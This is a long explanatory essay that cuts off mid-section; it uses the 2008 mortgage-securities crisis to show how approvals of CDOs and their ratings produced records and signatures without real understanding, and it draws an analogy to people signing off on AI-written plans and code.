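# The 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for human approval of AI-written plans and code

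## The mortgage securities of 2008 and who had to approve them

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began in the American mortgage market. In the years before it, lenders made many subprime loans, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit scores, and banks turned most of those loans into securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, put subprime lending in 2006 at $600 billion, or 23.5 percent of all mortgage lending. When house prices stopped rising, many borrowers across the country defaulted. Rating agencies began to downgrade the securities in bulk in July 2007. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG took some of the largest losses, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

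All of these securities had passed a series of approvals. An approval, or sign-off, is a recorded decision by a person or committee to accept responsibility for letting something go ahead. An "artifact" is the thing being approved, such as a security, a model, a risk report, a plan or code.

### One home loan, three securities

American banks used to keep the mortgages they made until the borrowers repaid them. By 1998 lenders were selling 64 percent of new mortgages, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a background paper by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

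Suppose a lender makes a subprime loan in 2006 and sells it to a bank. The bank pools it with many other loans and transfers the pool to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the loans. That company issues bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) and uses the borrowers' monthly payments to pay the bondholders. The bonds come in slices called tranches, which the company pays in a fixed order. Holders of the top tranche are paid first and earn the lowest interest, while holders of the bottom tranche receive whatever remains and take the first losses.

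Credit rating agencies, mainly Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade the tranches. AAA is the highest grade, the BBB grades are the lowest that count as "investment grade", and each step on the scale is a notch. S&P and Fitch base a grade on the probability of default, while Moody's bases it on expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money that investors lose in a default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) includes Moody's benchmarks for average losses on a $1 million bond over five years, which should be less than $16 for the top grade and less than $6,050 for Baa1 (the equivalent of BBB+). Since the 1970s, bond issuers rather than investors have paid for the ratings.

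Investors bought AAA tranches readily, but BBB tranches were harder to sell. Bankers therefore pooled BBB tranches from many RMBS, transferred the pool to a new company and cut that company's bonds into tranches too. This was called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Joe Donovan, a banker at Credit Suisse, told a conference of his colleagues, "So we created the investor." The agencies gave most of a typical CDO's bonds a AAA rating, although they had rated most of the tranches in its pool far lower.

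The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, traces one such chain, starting with a Citigroup RMBS called CMLTI 2006-NC2. Most of the bonds below AAA in that deal went into CDOs. One of the buyers was Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO underwritten by UBS and managed by Strategos Capital Management. At least half of Kleros III's own tranches below AAA then went into other CDOs. A CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Three companies stood between an investor in a CDO-squared and the homeowner, each with its own order of payment.

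### How losses climb the tranches

The commission staff's model securities illustrate the effect of the repackaging. In the model RMBS, AAA bonds make up 80 percent, A and AA bonds 15 percent, BBB bonds 3 percent and the bottom tranche 2 percent. The model CDO holds only BBB tranches, and its own bonds are 76 percent AAA, 14 percent A and AA, 6 percent BBB and 4 percent bottom tranche. A CDO-squared is assumed here to hold the BBB tranches of such CDOs and to divide its own bonds in the same proportions as they do.

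A tranche starts to lose money when losses in its pool reach *a*, the combined size of the tranches below it, and is wiped out when they reach *d*. If the pool loses a share *x* between *a* and *d*, the tranche loses (*x* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*) of its value. For the BBB tranche of the RMBS, *a* is 2 percent and *d* is 5 percent, so a 4 percent loss on the mortgages wipes out two thirds of the tranche. The CDO's pool then loses 67 percent, and its AAA tranche, with *a* at 24 percent and *d* at 100 percent, loses 56 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, assuming that every mortgage pool loses the same share.

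| Loss on the mortgages | RMBS, AAA tranche | RMBS, BBB tranche | CDO, AAA tranche | CDO-squared, AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 17% | 0 | 100% |
| 3% | 0 | 33% | 12% | 100% |
| 4% | 0 | 67% | 56% | 100% |
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tranches in the three AAA columns have the same rating but respond very differently to mortgage losses. The AAA tranche of the RMBS loses nothing until mortgage losses reach 20 percent. The AAA tranche of the CDO-squared goes from no loss to a total loss as mortgage losses rise by half a percentage point. The staff took the 4 percent loss figure from a 2006 description of a typical subprime deal, where it was the expected loss, so it is not an extreme case.

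Real deals had more protection than the model. The pool usually contained somewhat more in loans than the company owed on its bonds, and borrowers paid more interest than the bondholders received, so both margins absorbed some losses before any tranche did. The larger simplification in the model is that every pool does equally badly, and the main question about a CDO was whether that was realistic. *The Economics of Structured Finance*, by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, described how pooling and slicing can produce tranches far safer than the average asset in the pool. In an example that the commission's staff adapted from these economists, a CDO owns two $1 bonds, each with a one-in-two chance of default, and issues a senior and a junior tranche of $1 each. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails only when both bonds do, one time in four. If the bonds always default together,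 it fails one time in two, so it is no safer than either bond. The agencies assumed that BBB tranches from different pools would mostly fail separately, but the tranches failed together when house prices fell nationally.

Bankers often split the AAA part of a CDO again and called the upper slice "super senior", because it ranked above another AAA-rated tranche. This slice made up 70 to 80 percent of CDOs made from derivatives, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010). If 70 of the model CDO's 76 AAA points are super senior, a 4 percent loss on the mortgages still wipes out about half of that slice.

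A credit default swap is a derivative in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a named borrower or security defaults. A bank could keep a super senior tranche and buy this protection on it from AIG. Swaps could also replace the bonds inside a CDO. Investors in these "synthetic" CDOs earned premiums for insuring RMBS tranches that the CDO did not own, so a single home loan could affect investors who had no claim on it. By 2006, $117 billion of the $217 billion of CDOs based on asset-backed securities consisted wholly or partly of swaps. A manager had needed about nine months to collect $300 to $400 million of BBB bonds. With swaps, a manager could put together $1 to $2 billion in three to five weeks, so everyone who had to approve the deals faced larger ones that arrived faster.

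### The chain of approvals

| Step | Who approved | What the step was meant to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loan sampling | An outside review firm, for the bank buying the loans | Whether the loans obeyed the law, the lender's guidelines and the bank's own standards |
| Arranging bank | The deal team and its lawyers | Whether the pool, the tranches and the offering documents were fit to sell |
| Rating committee | Analysts and managers at the agency | Whether the risk of each tranche matched its grade |
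| Buying bank's risk control | Risk managers separate from the traders | Whether the position fitted the bank's limits and its valuation was sound |
| Executives and board | The bank's leadership | Whether the bank should carry so much of this risk |
| Auditor | An outside accounting firm | Whether the accounts fairly presented the bank's finances under accounting rules |
| Supervisor | Government examiners | Whether the bank held enough capital and managed its risks soundly |

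Clayton Holdings reviewed mortgage loans for most large Wall Street firms. It typically checked 10 percent of a pool, and as little as 5 percent at the height of the boom, according to staff testimony reported by the Huffington Post. A former Clayton executive said that the company rejected 28 percent of 911,000 loans it reviewed, and that the banks waived 39 percent of the rejected loans into their pools anyway, according to the trade publication HousingWire. The waived loans made up about 11 percent of those reviewed, or some 100,000 loans. They did not include loans whose defects were offset by other strengths, which Clayton put in a separate category. *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2010) reports Clayton's later objection that analysts had misread its reports. Even so, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the waivers, because the banks had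 seen the rejections.

The arranging bank's deal team sized each tranche to pass the rating agencies' tests. Michael Lamont, former co-head of the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told investigators that judging whether the agencies' models rested on the right assumptions "was not what we brought to the table". Wing Chau, who managed CDOs that Merrill Lynch mostly underwrote, said that he too relied on the agencies. Both men described a division of labor in which judging those assumptions was another firm's job. Firms on both sides of that division earned fees that grew with the volume of deals.

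At a rating agency, a lead analyst presented the deal to a rating committee, which discussed it and voted on a grade. Later approvals relied heavily on that grade. Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against one rated AAA or AA. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, its first oversight of the agencies but forbade it to regulate "the substance of the credit ratings". A supervisor who checked a bank's capital was therefore relying largely on the agency's vote, with no power to question the reasoning behind it.

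The buying bank ought to have been an independent check on the seller, but often it was the same firm. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS frequently kept the super senior tranches of CDOs they had arranged. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that securities firms took on a significant share of the risk from their own deals after AIG slowed its sale of protection in 2006. Risk managers then had to judge positions that their colleagues had created and earned fees on. They commonly measured a trading position by its value at risk, the loss it should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Boards and auditors saw the securities mostly as totals in reports and accounts.

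What was being approved changed at each step. Clayton approved loans, the arranger approved a structure, the committee approved a grade, risk control approved a position and the auditor approved a set of accounts. Nobody's job was to approve the whole chain from the homeowner to the balance sheet. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) argued that each repackaging lengthened the chain until the source and location of the underlying claims "became anyone's guess".

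### Record, signature and understanding

An approval can produce a record that a step took place, a signature accepting responsibility, and an understanding by the approver of what was approved. People tend to treat any one of these as evidence of the others, but some approvals of the mortgage securities produced only some of them.

An accurate record that a review took place can mislead if it leaves out what the review found. In 2006 Société Générale, a French bank, arranged a security from loans made by the lender Option One, and in presentations it told investors how it had reviewed the loans. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's employees had received information that a substantial number of the loans broke Option One's guidelines without adequate compensating strengths, and the bank did not disclose this to investors. The review had happened, and some people inside the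 bank knew what it had found.

A signature determines who must pay or answer for a failure. Lenders commonly warranted that the loans they sold had never been delinquent and complied with the law, and they promised to buy back any loan that breached those warranties. A lender could make this promise in good faith without examining every loan, because the promise assigned the cost of bad loans to the lender, and its value depended on whether the lender could still pay. Rating agencies, by contrast, claimed to have analyzed the security but described their ratings as opinions, and a federal securities rule exempted them from liability for misstatements in registration documents. In 1999 one American court held that an investor's reliance on a rating was "not reasonable", although regulators were relying on the same ratings.

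Understanding is harder to observe, and it leaves no record unless somebody tests for it. Understanding a security means knowing what would make it fail, and how likely that is, well enough to notice when a stated figure is wrong. An approver who understood the model CDO above could have said that its AAA tranche starts to lose money once mortgage losses pass about 2.7 percent, and could have explained how far house prices would have to fall to cause such losses. A signature on the deal is no evidence that the signer could have done this, and the later losses do not prove that the signer could not. AIG used its own models to decide how much super senior risk to insure, so it did not simply adopt the rating agencies' view. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that some market participants had understood the dangers all along.

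The same separation arises when people approve work by AI systems. A coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and runs code over many steps, can produce a plan of many pages or a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) of thousands of lines. The person who must approve it did not write it and may not have read it. Often that person has a summary, a set of passing tests and a diff (a display of every altered line) that is too long to study in the time available. Clicking "approve" takes a second. The project's history then records the approver's name and the time, and colleagues will hold the approver responsible for the change, whether or not the approver could explain what it does.

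## Why reading the documents was not enough

An approver who wanted to understand a mortgage security could start with its prospectus, which describes the pool and the order in which investors get paid, but reading it carefully would not have been enough. The documents behind a CDO-squared ran to far more pages than anyone could read. Software could help, but a thorough analysis of a CDO took more time and money than buyers were willing to spend. In theory, a seller could rig a set of CDOs in a way that no real buyer could detect. Even in an honest deal, a small error in one estimate could make a very risky tranche look very safe.

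### How long the documents were

In his 2009 speech, Haldane estimated how many pages a diligent investor would have to read to understand each kind of security. He put the typical prospectus at 200 pages for an RMBS and 300 pages for a CDO or a CDO-squared. A typical CDO held tranches of 150 RMBS, and a typical CDO-squared held tranches of 125 CDOs.

An investor in the CDO would need to read the CDO's prospectus and those of all 150 RMBS, a total of 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages. For the CDO-squared, Haldane calculated 300 + 200 × 150 × 300 × 125 = 1,125,000,300 pages, and he told his audience that the investor would have to read more than a billion.

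That formula mistakenly multiplies the 200 pages of an RMBS prospectus by the 300 pages of a CDO prospectus, as if the investor had to reread all 150 RMBS prospectuses for every page of the CDO's. Adding the CDO's 300 pages to the 150 × 200 pages of its RMBS prospectuses gives 30,300 pages for each of the 125 CDOs. The total is then 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages, about 1/300 of Haldane's figure.

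Even the corrected total is a maximum, because it assumes that no two CDOs hold tranches of the same RMBS. Haldane stated this assumption for his count of the mortgages behind a CDO-squared, which came to 93,750,000, but not for his count of pages. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014) noted in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* that even 19.6 million mortgages would have been nearly half of all those outstanding in the United States. Haldane's maximum is roughly twice the number that existed, so real deals must have overlapped heavily. An investor needs to read a shared prospectus only once, so the total falls again if the 125 CDOs drew on 1,000 different RMBS between them, a number chosen here for illustration.

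| Way of counting | Pages for one CDO-squared |
|---|---|
| Haldane's formula | 1,125,000,300 |
| Adding up all the documents, with no overlap | 3,787,800 |
| Adding up each document once, with 1,000 RMBS in all | 237,800 |

Even at the lowest page count, an investor reading a page every two minutes would need about 7,900 hours, or four years of full-time work, before making a single purchase. Haldane's conclusion that investors skipped their due diligence for lack of time still holds after the correction, but it applies much less to a plain RMBS, whose 200 pages a buyer could read in a day.

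Some of the relevant documents did not exist when the investor bought the CDO. Hardie and MacKenzie describe a "ramp-up period" of up to six months in many CDOs, during which the manager kept buying assets with the investors' money. Managers could also sell assets and reinvest repayments, within limits set in the contract. Some investors who bought a CDO in 2005 later found that it had acquired loans made in 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were much worse.

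Page counts, like line counts in a pull request, measure how much there is to read but not how hard it is to understand. The prospectus gave the rules for dividing money among the tranches, but an investor who had read them still had to calculate what each tranche would receive if, say, 8 percent of borrowers defaulted and selling their houses recovered half of what they owed.

### What the analysis cost

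Investors who did this calculation mostly used a program called Intex. The arranging bank entered a deal's payment rules into a file, and a buyer could load the file, choose rates of default and early repayment, and see how much money each tranche would receive. Hardie and MacKenzie learned of the program's importance by interviewing 90 people who had worked in or around this market, including traders, modelers, regulators and rating agency staff. Intex did not supply the default rate, so users had to choose it themselves.

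The method was practical for one RMBS. A trader who demonstrated it to Hardie and MacKenzie said that a run on his bank's own computers took less than ten seconds. A rough price required about 100,000 runs with different assumptions, and good measures of risk required a million. At ten seconds each, 100,000 runs take about 12 days on one computer, or a few hours on a hundred.

A CDO required a run for each RMBS in its pool and another to combine the results. One interviewee described starting a single scenario in the evening and reading the result the next morning. At that speed, 100,000 scenarios would take a thousand computers 100 nights, even if they divided the work perfectly. But as the boom went on, the time CDO managers had to analyze the RMBS tranches they were buying shrank from a week to a day or less, and one manager said his firm did it "in an hour or two". CDO analysts typically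 ran a base case and a few bad cases, perhaps only three. Some pairs of CDOs also held tranches of each other, which made the calculation circular and even one run practically impossible.

Hardie and MacKenzie argue that the securities could never have earned investors enough to pay for proper analysis. They took three real deals and calculated the yearly return on $100 million invested in the highest-yielding AAA tranche of each. The return is the margin over LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to one another, which stands in for the investor's cost of borrowing. The RMBS was CMLTI 2006-NC2, the Citigroup deal whose lower tranches went into Kleros III and other CDOs. The CDO was an earlier deal in the Kleros series, and the CDO-squared was Timberwolf I.

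| | RMBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over LIBOR | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Yearly return on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Mortgages behind the security | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Repackaging raised the return about fivefold and the number of mortgages more than four-thousandfold. Hardie and MacKenzie think this was unavoidable because the homeowners' payments are fixed. Each new layer of repackaging divides the same payments in a more complicated way, so the analysis takes more work without any more money to pay for it.

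The per-mortgage figures are less precise than they look. The counts for the CDO and the CDO-squared are estimates that again ignore overlap, and a large bank could spread the cost of studying Californian loans over every deal that contained them. Hardie and MacKenzie themselves call the comparison simplistic and say an investor did not have to follow every loan. The Intex running times are better evidence because people who used the program reported them, though from memory.

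Another problem with the argument is that the cost of analysis should be compared with the loss it prevents, not with the yearly margin. How large that loss looked depended on whether the investor believed the rating. Moody's benchmark for its top grade implies an average loss of less than $1,600 on $100 million over five years. An investor who trusted the grade would have valued even a perfect analysis at less than $1,600, and so would have thought it wasteful to check the grade. An investor who saw a 2 percent chance that the investment would lose half its value despite the grade would have valued the same analysis at up to $1 million.

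Some firms did pay for deeper analysis. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees said that Goldman Sachs used a "computer farm" in New Jersey to run a method that went part of the way down to the mortgages. Hedge funds that bet against mortgage securities stood to gain many times their outlay if they were right, and they could spend weeks on the work because nobody was hurrying them to buy. Even they mostly bet against RMBS rather than CDOs, which may mean that they also found CDOs hard to analyze. For a buyer who wanted a safe asset with a slightly higher yield, the extra return was too small to justify a proper analysis. Hardie and MacKenzie still think such buyers should have recognized how much more analysis the securities needed.

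Before the CDO boom, specialist investors bought the BBB tranches of RMBS. They earned high returns, stood to lose money early if borrowers defaulted, and took the time to go through the electronic loan records. Buyers of the AAA tranches relied on this work without paying for it. CDO managers then began to buy the same BBB tranches at lower yields and with less time to check the loans, and the specialists stopped buying. After that, AAA investors who assumed that the buyers of the lower tranches had checked the loans were usually wrong.

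### Whether a buyer could detect a rigged CDO

Three computer scientists and an economist at Princeton studied whether a seller could still cheat a buyer who had unlimited patience, every document and the right model of how loans default. Their result is a conditional proof (Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*).

Some problems are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product takes a long search. No existing computer can complete that search for numbers with a thousand digits, so only the person who made up the problem knows the answer.

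In the model, a seller owns loans in many classes, such as loans from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan defaults. Each loan in the other classes has a 50% chance of defaulting. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only how common lemons are likely to be. The seller sorts the loans into many CDOs, takes each loan in a CDO from a different class, and publishes the full contents of every CDO. In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed sum if its defaults stay within a threshold and nothing otherwise.

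In an example with numbers chosen for this report, each CDO contains 400 loans and fails if more than 230 of them default, and 2 percent of the classes are lemons. If the seller distributes the loans at random, a CDO contains about 8 lemons, has about 204 defaults on average, and fails about 0.4 percent of the time. If the seller puts 60 lemons into one CDO, its average number of defaults rises to 230 and it fails nearly half the time. Random variation in the number of defaults grows with the square root of the number of loans, so the seller can use up the safety margin by planting only a few times that square root (here three times 20).

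The seller does this to some of the CDOs, a group that Arora and colleagues call the "boobytrap", and leaves the others with slightly fewer lemons than chance would give them. A buyer can see which classes went into which CDO but does not know which classes are bad. The only sign of rigging is that some group of classes turns up together too often in some group of CDOs. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every possible group, and would find no such cluster in an honest set of CDOs. But there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000, which is too many to test one by one.

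Computer scientists call the search for such a cluster the densest subgraph problem. Arora and colleagues assume that no algorithm can reliably tell a random arrangement from one with a planted cluster in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that, under this assumption, a seller can plant a boobytrap that no real buyer can distinguish from chance. They measure the damage as a "lemon cost", which is how much the securities' expected value falls when the number of lemons goes from zero to its maximum and the seller places them as profitably as possible.

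The table applies their formulas to a market with four classes of loans for every CDO and 400 loans in each. It sets the cost of buying the loans directly at 1. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show only orders of magnitude.

| What the buyer buys | Lemon cost if the buyer can rule out rigging | Lemon cost if the buyer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 1 | 1 |
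| CDOs that pay all or nothing | 0.2 | 2 |
| Senior tranches of ordinary CDOs | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With all-or-nothing CDOs, packaging the loans protects a buyer who can check for rigging but doubles the lemon cost for one who cannot. With ordinary tranches, a buyer is better off with even a rigged CDO than with the loans themselves, though ten times worse off than with an honest CDO. The gap between buyers who can check and those who cannot is wider for a CDO-squared. In the all-or-nothing version, the lemon cost is close to zero for a buyer who can check and about half the value of all the loans for one who cannot.

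The proof depends on several simplifications and on the unproven assumption that the densest subgraph problem is hard. The best known algorithms fail on that problem, and cryptographers have proposed basing encryption on a variant of it. The result also describes only how the difficulty grows as the market grows, so it does not establish that a particular portfolio from 2006 was beyond a particular bank's computers. The ordinary tranches, which are the securities closest to what investors bought, show the smaller effect. Arora and colleagues also sketch a different derivative design that would resist this kind of tampering, at least in their simplified setting.

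The proof is not evidence that any seller rigged its CDOs. Arora and colleagues accept that historical data could hardly settle the matter, because there is no public record of the banks' trades and in some versions of the model a buyer could not prove the rigging even after the losses. Hardie and MacKenzie doubt that sellers' secret knowledge was the main problem, because banks that arranged CDOs, and owned companies that made the mortgages, lost heavily on AAA tranches of their own deals. But if the proof's assumption holds, publishing every detail of a set of CDOs would not by itself have let buyers verify that the sellers had built them fairly.

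### How small errors grew

Buyers in that model know the chance that an ordinary loan will default, but real buyers had to estimate it, and repackaging the loans magnified any error in their estimates.

In a simple example, a pool holds 10 loans that default independently of one another, and its middle tranche starts to lose money at the second default. If each loan defaults with probability *p*, the chance that at least two do is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹. For a loan risk of 5 percent, this is 8.6 percent. Ten such tranches from separate pools then go into a second pool, whose senior tranche loses money only when four or more of the 10 have lost money. The same kind of calculation, with 8.6 percent in place of *p* and the terms for zero, one, two and three losses subtracted from 1, gives a risk of about 0.8 percent, compared with 5 percent for each original loan. The next table gives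 the results for higher loan risks.

| Default risk of each loan | Risk to the middle tranche of the first pool | Risk to the senior tranche of the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 6% | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| 7.5% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 25.7% |

When the loan risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the risk to the first tranche triples and the risk to the second rises 34-fold. The senior tranche of the second pool is then about five times as likely to lose money as a single loan was to default under the original estimate.

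Larger pools make the change more abrupt. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big to Save*, with 100 independent mortgages that each have a 5 percent risk of default. A tranche that fails when 10 or more of the mortgages default has a 2.82 percent chance of failing. If a banker pools 100 of these tranches and creates a new tranche that fails when 10 or more of them fail, its chance of failing is about 0.05 percent. If the risk on each mortgage is 6 percent instead, the first tranche has a 7.8 percent chance of failing and the second has a 25 percent chance. Underestimating the mortgage risk by one percentage point therefore understates the risk of the final security more than 400-fold.

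Coval and colleagues ran a fuller version of this experiment by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money on a bond that defaulted. Defaults within a pool were moderately correlated, and defaults in different pools were independent. Each pool had a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6 percent, a middle tranche for losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche for the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second pool and divided it at the same points. They graded every tranche by comparing its simulated risk with the historical default rates behind Fitch's credit ratings. Then they raised the default risk of the bonds and graded the tranches again. The grades below omit plus and minus signs.

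| Default risk of each bond | First pools, middle tranche | First pools, senior tranche | Second pool, middle tranche | Second pool, senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |

The second pool held only BBB tranches, yet its middle tranche began with the highest grade. When the default risk of the underlying bonds rose to 7.5 percent, which moved those bonds only from one BB grade to another, the middle tranche fell to the bottom of investment grade. At 10 percent it lost half of its expected payoff. The senior tranche above it kept its AAA grade until the default risk reached 12.5 percent, when it fell straight to B. The senior tranche of the first pools was also downgraded, but it lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff when the default risk doubled to 10 percent. Errors in the assumed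 correlation between defaults did far more damage in the second pool than in the first.

Coval and colleagues chose these numbers to resemble structured finance in general and did not fit them to the mortgage market, which was worse in some respects. An RMBS tranche has already been through one round of pooling and slicing, so a CDO made of such tranches corresponds to the second pool in the simulation, and a CDO-squared adds a third round that they did not simulate. Pools of subprime loans also overlapped in region and year of origin, so the simulation's assumption that pools were independent was too optimistic.

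The ratings left little room for error. In Fitch's historical figures for corporate bonds, yearly default rates ranged only from 0.02 to 0.75 percent across the ten investment grades, from AAA down to BBB−. Agencies had decades of corporate bond records from which to make such fine distinctions, but little history for subprime loans, which lenders had only recently begun to make on a large scale. An analyst could defend an estimate of 5 percent or 7.5 percent with much the same evidence, and in the simulation that choice decided whether the middle tranche of the second pool deserved AAA or BBB.

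## How rating models and rating committees worked

An analyst rating a CDO based the default estimate for each bond in the pool on the bond's existing rating, not on a study of the underlying mortgages. A model combined these estimates with assumptions about how often the bonds would default together, and a committee voted on the result.

*Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010) gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission a detailed account of this process at Moody's. Witt rated CDOs there from 2000 and was a managing director in the CDO group from March 2004 to September 2005.

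### From the bank's proposal to the rating letter

A rating began when an investment bank described to a managing director at the agency a CDO it planned to sell in a month or two. The director assigned a quantitative analyst and a legal analyst, and the bank sent them the proposed tranches and a description of the pool.

The pool was often incomplete at this stage, so the analysts assessed a projected one. If the CDO's manager would be free to trade, Moody's analysts generally worked from the limits in the contract rather than the bonds the CDO held. McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010) describe this practice in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, a joint statement to a Senate subcommittee by Moody's chief executive and the head of its derivatives group. In such a deal the committee was partly grading the rules about what the manager could buy.

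The bank's staff usually had a good idea of what the model would show before they applied. Moody's published its CDO method on its website, and CDO structurers had free access to rating agency software, according to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009). Witt defended publishing the method because outsiders could catch departures from it and suggest improvements, though he accepted that issuers would design their deals to fit it. A programmer who adjusts code until it passes a known set of tests does much the same thing, and the passing result is then weaker evidence that the code works.

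The offering documents typically made the sale conditional on each tranche receiving a particular grade. If the agency would not give that grade, the bank had to change the deal or pay a small fee and take it to another agency.

The quantitative analyst ran the model under several combinations of interest rates, default timing and early repayment. This produced about 100 expected-loss figures per deal, and Moody's had guidelines for converting them into grades. The legal analyst reviewed the contracts. The analysts then presented their case to the rating committee, which a managing director usually chaired. McDaniel and Yoshizawa told the senators that a simple majority decided, and that the most senior members voted last to avoid influencing the junior ones. Just before the sale closed, the agency sent the arranger a letter stating the grade of every tranche.

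### Ratings as default estimates

Different analysts at Moody's had already rated the RMBS tranches in the pool. They estimated total losses on the underlying mortgages from data on each loan, such as the borrower's credit score, the equity in the home and how fully the lender had documented the borrower's income. They then judged how much protection each tranche had against those losses. They did not see the loan files. The lender or the bank supplied the data without borrowers' names, and Moody's relied on the lender's warranties and on securities disclosure laws to ensure the data were accurate.

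The CDO analysts started from the ratings that the underlying bonds already had. They converted each rating into a default probability using standard tables, which Moody's had compiled from the long-term record of its ratings. For a pool of BBB bonds, the probability was about 5 percent. Witt called the ratings of the underlying bonds "the most important input" in almost all of Moody's CDO methods. If the RMBS analysts had rated a bond too generously, the CDO model could not reveal the mistake because it contained no information about the mortgages.

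When some bonds in a CDO's pool had grades only from S&P or Fitch, Moody's gave the CDO a lower rating unless the issuer paid extra for Moody's to estimate grades for those bonds. Many issuers responded by not hiring Moody's to rate their CDOs. Witt regularly received spreadsheets of CDOs that Moody's had not rated, often with a request to find out why. He and his superior also visited one issuer to discuss how Moody's could make the estimates cheaper and faster.

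In September 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group that rated mortgage CDOs, told Witt that large-scale RMBS downgrades were imminent. He feared that his supervisor would force him to keep rating new CDOs from the old RMBS grades, and that Moody's would then have to downgrade the new CDOs at once. Witt, who had left the CDO group by then, told the head of credit policy, who immediately changed the policy so that new CDO ratings would allow for the coming downgrades. A few weeks later Moody's moved Kolchinsky to a subsidiary outside the rating agency. Witt wrote that he never learned the whole story. Kolchinsky understood what was wrong with the ratings he had to approve, but by Witt's account the policy changed only after the two men went around Kolchinsky's superiors.

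### The Gaussian copula

The model also needed a figure for how closely the bonds' defaults were linked. By 2005 banks and rating agencies mostly used a formula called the Gaussian copula for this.

In its simplest version, the one-factor copula, every bond has a hidden score:

X = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·ε

*M* represents the state of the economy, which is the same for every bond, and *ε* represents factors that affect only that bond. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *ρ*, which is between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the scores of any two bonds. If *ρ* is 0, the economy has no effect on the scores, and if it is 1, every bond has the same score.

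A bond defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the analyst sets so that the bond's overall chance of default is *p*. The function Φ(*x*) gives the probability that a standard normal draw is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(*p*). For a *p* of 5 percent it is −1.645. Once *M* is known, the bonds default independently of one another, each with this probability:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ·M) / √(1 − ρ))

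Suppose *p* is 5 percent and the economy has a bad year, with *M* at −2. Under the model, the chance of a year at least this bad is about 2.3 percent. If *ρ* is 0.05, the numerator is −1.645 + 0.447 = −1.198 and the denominator is 0.975, so the result is Φ(−1.229), or about 11 percent. If *ρ* is 0.20, the result is Φ(−0.839), or about 20 percent. The table also includes a normal year and a worse one.

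| State of the economy | Default rate, ρ = 0 | Default rate, ρ = 0.05 | Default rate, ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0 (normal) | 5% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| M = −2 (bad) | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| M = −3 (very bad) | 5% | 16% | 37% |

Averaged over all possible states of the economy, the default rate is 5 percent in every column. Raising *ρ* makes normal years slightly better and bad years much worse, which hardly matters to someone who owns the whole pool but matters a great deal to the owner of a senior tranche. Suppose a very large pool of such bonds, in which a default wipes out a bond completely and the senior tranche loses money once 30 percent of the bonds have defaulted. The chance that the senior tranche loses money is about one in five million when *ρ* is 0.05 and about one in 230 when *ρ* is 0.20.

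Witt disliked the copula partly because it used the normal distribution, whose thin tails make extreme events very rare. He thought this was a particular problem for CDOs of highly rated bonds. He also thought that errors in simulations were too hard to catch. Coding errors in the rating of CPDOs, which were leveraged bets on credit default swaps, later gave this view some support.

### Where the correlations came from

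Until mid-2005, Moody's rated mortgage CDOs with the binomial expansion technique. This method treated the pool as a smaller number of identical bonds that defaulted independently, a number called the diversity score. The more the real bonds tended to default together, the lower the score.

In Witt's example, $100 million of BBB bonds back a senior tranche of $70 million. Each bond has a 5 percent chance of default, and a default wipes out the bond. With a diversity score of 10, the model contains ten bonds of $10 million each, and the senior tranche loses money if more than three of them default. The table extends his example to other scores.

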